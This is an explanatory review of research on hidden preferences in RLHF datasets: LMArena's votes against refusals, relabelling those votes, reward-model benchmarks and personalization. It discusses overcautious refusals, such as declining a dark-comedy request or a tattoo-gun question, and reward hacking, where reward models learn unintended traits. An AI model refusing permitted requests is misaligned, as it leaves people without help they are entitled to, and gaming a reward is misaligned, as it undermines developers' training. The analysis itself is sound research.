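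All of this evidence is observational, but *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment. The researchers gave 480 people requests with either a benign or a malicious motive to imagine, and assigned each person a full answer or some form of refusal. Participants preferred full answers whatever their assigned motive. A vague answer with general information but no actionable details produced less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal. Participants only imagined their motives, but the result suggests that LMArena's voters aren't alone in disliking refusals. It also supports the idea that HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF reward refusals largely because of what their annotators were asked to judge.

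### Mixing datasets with opposite preferences

Developers often combine several preference datasets before fine-tuning a model. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or influence the model in unexpected ways, because standard RLHF doesn't represent disagreement between annotators.

Refusals give a rough idea of what could happen when datasets with opposing preferences are combined. The refusing response wins about 34.5% of the time in LMArena but about 67% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, going by the −34 points there for fulfilling a harmful request. With equal numbers of such pairs from each dataset, refusals would win about 51% of the time overall, and a reward model that learned only this average would barely favor either response. With unequal numbers, the dataset with more of them would determine which response the model favored, perhaps without the developer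 noticing.

A real reward model can do better than the average because its score depends on the prompt. If LMArena's requests are mostly for risqué fiction and PKU-SafeRLHF's mostly for help with wrongdoing, the model could learn to reward writing the fiction and refusing to help with the wrongdoing. The conflict is more serious where similar requests appear in both datasets with opposite labels. A developer can use WIMHF to find possible conflicts, but Movva and colleagues didn't train models on mixtures of datasets to test their effect.

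### From a correlation to a preference

In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability and eco-friendly options has a Δwin-rate of −34 points. Movva and colleagues doubt that this reflects indifference to the environment, because 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. That is only weak evidence, since many people in the centre have no strong feelings about sustainability.

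In two examples, even someone who cares a lot about the climate could easily reject the losing response. One user wanted ideas for a stylish formal outfit. The winning response suggested a classic tuxedo, while the losing one said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or thrift shopping. In the other example, a beginner wanted help building a website, and the losing response began with the site's environmental impact.

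Other features follow the same pattern. Responses do better when they don't emphasize community ties (+20) or technological solutions (+19) and when they avoid an economic framing (+14). They do worse when they offer cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details (−25). The prompt for diverse values probably led the model to push themes into answers where they didn't belong, since it would be odd for annotators to dislike the environment, their communities, technology, economics and spirituality all at once. One annotator praised a response about a Barcelona restaurant for mentioning local and sustainable ingredients, which are relevant to a restaurant recommendation.

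Annotators' values probably still contribute to the sustainability effect, because its size varies significantly with their politics and country. A direct test would compare the effect on prompts where sustainability is relevant with the effect on prompts where it isn't. WIMHF doesn't do this by default, since it leaves out the prompt and estimates one average effect per feature.

The distinction matters because of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a trait its developers never meant to reward. A reward model trained on Community Alignment might learn to penalize sustainability in general, even when a user asks how to cut household waste. Movva and colleagues suggest that developers who spot such a risk collect responses that guard against it. For sustainability, developers could add pairs in which the eco-friendly answer is the relevant one.

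Movva and colleagues see a similar risk in HH-RLHF, where expressing uncertainty or deflecting has a Δwin-rate of −14. The annotators may have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, but a model could learn never to admit doubt. This would fit earlier research that found training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident. The paper also reports a consistent aversion to clarifying questions, but its full results are more mixed. Giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions has a Δwin-rate of +7, yet asking for clarification instead of giving substantive advice has one of +3.

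In the preprint, Movva and colleagues' table captions refer to the number of features that "affect" preference. They changed this to "predict" in the ICLR version, which is more accurate because the regression controls only for length.

A counterfactual check changes one trait of a response and leaves the rest alone, which can help separate causes from correlations. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test explanations of reward models' scores. A language model proposes a trait that might explain why one response scored higher than another. An editing model then adds the trait to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it.

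Across three reward models, only 35–38% of the explanations GPT-4o proposed passed both tests. He and colleagues then trained smaller models to write explanations that pass, which raised the rate to 38–48%. These percentages don't apply to WIMHF's features, because explaining one pair is different from describing an average over thousands of pairs. The editing model may also change more than the intended trait. Still, the low pass rates show that sensible-sounding explanations of a preference are often wrong.

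The same check would work for the sustainability example. A developer could add an eco-friendly suggestion to answers about formal outfits and to answers about household waste, then see whether a reward model trained on Community Alignment gives them lower scores. If scores fall in both cases, the model has learned to penalize sustainability itself. Finding out what the annotators prefer would require new human labels on the edited responses.

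## Relabelling harmful preferences and personalizing harmless ones

A developer who finds an unwanted preference in a dataset can change the data before training a model on it. Movva and colleagues tried this with LMArena's votes against refusals. They also tested whether learning each annotator's taste in formatting, a harmless preference, would improve predictions of that person's choices.

### Reversing votes against refusals

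Researchers already had evidence that training on LMArena votes could make a model less safe. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Tülu 2 13B, a chat model built on Llama 2, separately on each of 14 preference datasets. The model initially averaged 91.8 on two safety benchmarks. Direct preference optimization on a 2023 release of 20,465 LMArena votes cut this to 67.3, and a 2024 release of 34,269 votes cut it to 58.1. No other dataset took it below 89. But the LMArena votes also raised the model's instruction-following score from 44 to about 51, which gave developers some reason to keep them.

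Movva and colleagues tried to keep the useful votes and reverse the harmful ones. They ranked LMArena's preference pairs by the size of the refusal feature's value, so that the clearest cases of one model refusing and the other complying came first. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs, fine-tuned a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on the altered dataset, and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

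The reward model scored 8.9% on the benchmark's safety questions when trained on the original votes, and 46.2% when trained with 1,000 pairs relabelled. The paper reports this gain as "+37%", meaning percentage points. Scores on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has a reward model score four responses to each safety prompt, and the model passes if it gives the single correct response the highest score. Random guessing therefore gets 25%. The model trained on the original votes got 8.9%, which means the votes had taught it to favour the wrong responses. The model trained on the relabelled data got 46.2%, so it still failed more than half of the prompts.

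Other reward models do much better. Malik and colleagues trained several on the Tulu 3 mixture, and these scored between 78% and 87% on safety, though the comparison isn't quite fair because they were larger, with at least 7 billion parameters. They learned to favour refusals on the benchmark even though WIMHF found that the mixture's labels slightly favour complying with requests that break content guidelines. This may be because the language models they started from had already had some safety training. A dataset's average preference is therefore an imperfect predictor of how a model trained on it will behave.

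Movva and colleagues also didn't use the reward model to train a chatbot, and a reward model's benchmark scores only roughly predict how good the resulting chatbot will be. Malik and colleagues trained chatbots with 17 different reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. Reward models with overall scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good chatbots. One that scored 73, but was built from a different model than the chatbot, barely improved it. These results are averages over nine tasks, so they don't show how a gain in the reward model's safety score carries over to the chatbot.

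Ivison and colleagues come closer to answering that question. When they trained Tülu 2 with PPO and a reward model based on the 2023 LMArena votes, its safety score fell to 79.4, a drop about half as large as with direct preference optimization. Repeating that experiment with relabelled votes would show how much of the loss relabelling prevents.

### What the safety test rewards

RewardBench 2's safety prompts can't detect a reward model that favours refusing too much. Each of the 450 prompts comes with one response that doesn't comply and three that do, and the one that doesn't comply is always correct, so a reward model that favoured refusing every request, even harmless ones, would get a perfect score on them.

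Even some of the benchmark's correct answers are debatable. In one example from Malik and colleagues, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun. The response marked correct refuses, citing the risk of infection and scarring, but many people would prefer an answer that explained how to avoid those risks. The safety section of the original *RewardBench* (2024) tested both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they avoid refusing harmless ones that contain alarming words.

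This gap matters because some of the refusals that relabelling rewards look overcautious. In one of the LMArena pairs with the highest feature values, the user asks for a mock interview with a plane crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. One model wrote the dark comedy, the other declined because of the "implied harmful acts", and the voter chose the comedy. Swapping that label trains a reward model to score the refusal higher. Other swaps are easier to defend, such as one that favours a refusal to make a story more explicit about a woman's "forbidden relationship" with her dog. Pasch's moderation-tool results suggest such debatable refusals may be common on LMArena.

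The stable scores on mathematics and instruction following don't rule out that relabelling makes a reward model favour unnecessary refusals, since those questions rarely test for this. A developer would need to add harmless prompts on which refusing is the wrong answer, then check that relabelling doesn't lower the score on them.

### Choosing which votes to change

Movva and colleagues report how the relabelled data compare with the original data, but not how they compare with data that omit the same pairs. Deleting a pair only removes the original preference from training, while swapping its labels trains the model on the opposite preference. Swapping therefore probably has a larger effect on safety, but it does more damage when the refusal was unjustified. Deletion would suit a developer who wants neither to reward nor to penalize refusals in borderline cases.

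A second missing comparison is with other ways of selecting the pairs. In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that a researcher couldn't have specified in advance, and less useful when the concept is already known. Two of them, Movva and Pierson, also helped develop WIMHF. In one study that the position paper reviews, at least four simpler methods beat an SAE at detecting 500 given concepts in text, including asking a language model whether the concept was present.

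Peng and colleagues add that errors in an SAE do little harm during discovery. Once a feature has a name, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and check whether the pattern holds, after which "the activations are no longer needed". Errors matter more when someone acts on the activations themselves, as in relabelling, where every pair that the SAE ranks too highly becomes a wrong label in the training data.

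By this argument, WIMHF is no longer needed once it has found the refusal feature. A developer could then have a language model check whether exactly one response in each pair refuses and whether fulfilling the request would cause harm. Swapping labels only when both are true would leave the plane crash comedy's labels unchanged. Movva and colleagues had already used a language model for something similar to the first check when they filtered out LMArena pairs with an explicit refusal.

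The SAE has some advantages here, since its values are already available for every pair and a developer can use them to rank the pairs and start with the most extreme. The studies that Peng and colleagues review also tested SAEs trained on the internal activity of language models, which may behave differently from a small SAE trained on embedding differences. A direct comparison would settle the matter and require few resources.

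The swapping may also have reversed some votes for refusing, since the paper describes no exception for pairs in which the voter had already chosen the refusal. This probably happened rarely, because voters almost always chose the compliant response in the most extreme pairs.

Even with better selection, relabelling replaces the voters' judgment with the curator's. Someone who asked for erotic fiction and voted for the model that wrote it wasn't mistaken about their own preference. A developer may have good legal or ethical reasons to overrule that vote, but the altered record no longer shows what a person preferred. Anyone who publishes a relabelled dataset should therefore mark the pairs they changed, so later users can decide whether they agree.

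### Recomputed LMArena ratings

LMArena's votes also determine a public ranking of models. Movva and colleagues recomputed the ratings of 30 models after swapping the labels of the same 1,000 pairs, and 16 ratings changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, gained 112 points and overtook Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from the same year. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, fell five places. All three models are now old, so the changes matter mainly as a measure of how much refusals can affect a ranking.

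The ratings use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one model is rated d points above another, its expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 50-point lead should win 57% of the time, and one with a 112-point lead should win 66%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain would therefore turn an even match into one it should win about two-thirds of the time.

That is a surprisingly large change from relabelling 1,000 votes. A model would need about one in six of its results reversed to go from winning 50% of its matches to winning 66%. Either the relabelled pairs mostly involve a few models, or each rating is based on fairly few votes after Movva and colleagues' filtering.

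Movva and colleagues describe the exercise as excluding misaligned preferences from evaluation, but swapping a label goes further, because it gives the model that refused a win even if its refusal was unnecessary or unhelpfully worded. Deleting the pairs would have moved the ratings less and would have been easier to interpret, as a ranking of how well the models do when neither clearly refuses. The recomputed ranking instead mixes the quality of a model's answers with how often it refuses. Consistent with this, the newer, higher-rated models tended to lose the most points, which the researchers take to mean that those models refuse less often.

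### Preferences that differ between annotators

Unlike relabelling, which corrects a preference as an error, personalization treats it as a matter of taste, on which a model can reasonably give different people different answers. Movva and colleagues studied personalization on Community Alignment, the only one of the seven datasets they examined that had enough labels per annotator.

They call a feature subjective if its effect varies between annotators. To measure this, they gave each annotator a separate coefficient in the regression that predicts choices:

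Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + β_a z + γℓ), with β_a ~ Normal(β, τ²)

Here β_a is how strongly annotator a favours the feature, β is the average over all annotators, and τ is the spread around that average. When τ is large, annotators differ widely in how strongly they favour the feature, even if most of them lean the same way.

| Feature | Average effect (β) | Spread (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative prose instead of an itemized list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
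| Unstructured prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Direct, practical suggestions, without reframing the prompt as an ethical or systemic critique | +0.39 | 0.22 |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| No discussion of food or cooking | +0.02 | 0.07 |

Prose versus lists is by far the most divisive feature. The average annotator prefers lists, but some prefer prose. Zero lies 0.37/0.42, or about 0.88, standard deviations above the average, so the formula, which assumes a normal distribution, estimates that 18.9% of annotators prefer prose. Movva and colleagues report 18%, and rounding in the published values can explain the difference. The same calculation suggests that about 10% of annotators favour responses that emphasize sustainability, even though the average annotator penalizes such responses heavily.

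These shares depend on the assumption that preferences follow a normal distribution, but the ordering of the features seems fairly reliable. When Movva and colleagues randomly split the annotators into two halves and estimated the spreads separately for each half, the two feature rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

To test personalization, the researchers first fitted a general model on the half of annotators who had labelled the least. For each of the other annotators, they adjusted only the coefficient for prose versus lists, using between 1 and 16 of that annotator's conversations. The adjustment started from the general model's value, so a few unusual choices couldn't move the coefficient far. They then predicted the annotator's choices in the remaining conversations.

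The improvement was statistically significant but small, at most 1.1% in AUC with 16 conversations. One reason is that the prose feature is active in only 16% of Community Alignment's pairs, so the adjustment can't affect predictions for the rest. Randomly chosen conversations are also an inefficient way to learn someone's taste for prose, since the feature is inactive in most of the comparisons. With only a few conversations, Movva and colleagues got larger gains by picking those in which the feature was strongest.

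"What's In My Human Feedback" acknowledges that methods which adapt to everything about a user might predict choices better. It argues for adjusting one feature because a developer can then see what is being personalized and leave out anything risky. A model that learns all of a user's preferences may also learn their politics and start telling them what they already believe, which a model that learns only whether they like lists can't do. The demographic results give this argument some support. The preference for prose varies significantly with age, education and gender but not with politics, whereas the aversion to sustainability does vary significantly with politics.

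Style and values aren't always easy to separate. The description of the third feature in the table above combines directness, which sounds like a matter of style, with the absence of ethical and systemic critiques. This feature divides annotators about as much as sustainability does. A developer who personalized it would give some users more practical answers but also fewer objections to their plans. The description helps the developer notice this, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

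### Letting people correct the inferences

WIMHF infers an annotator's preference from their choices but does not check whether the inference is right. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested a method that does. They call WIMHF's approach "bottom-up" because it starts from differences in the data. Their method also works top-down. A language model generates reasons why someone might choose each option and condenses them into a short list of dimensions, such as emotional depth for films or privacy for moral dilemmas. A regression then finds a direction in the embedding space that matches each dimension.

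In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. For the participants who were shown only the choices, the named dimensions predicted choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

The other participants also saw three inferences after every choice, for example that they liked action films. One group could keep or remove each inference, and the other could change its strength on a five-level scale that ran from "skip" to "love" for films. The final model combined these edits with the choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared it with a model that used the same dimensions but ignored the edits, and asked participants which of the two resulting profiles described them better.

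| Experiment | Type of edit | Change in accuracy (points) | Preference for the edited profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas | Change the strength | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films | Change the strength | +2.6 | +1.37 |

The last column comes from a six-point scale where positive values favour the edited profile. Participants preferred that profile in all four cases, including the one where editing didn't improve predictions. People may like a description of themselves because they helped write it, so a user's approval is weak evidence that a personalized model has learned their preferences correctly.

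However, predicting choices accurately isn't the only goal. Someone who always picks action films may still want to watch more serious ones, and an edit lets them say so. Movva and colleagues raise a similar concern that personalization based only on behaviour may not give users what they say they want.

The fewer choices the model had seen, the more the edits helped. WIMHF's personalization also works with little data, 16 conversations or fewer, so the two methods could complement each other. A developer could show users an inference, such as that they prefer lists, and let them correct it before it affects any answers.

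Nobody has yet shown that this works for chatbots. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to chatbot responses, but without human participants. The method's 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films, so an editable profile built from them would leave out most of what distinguishes one answer from another.
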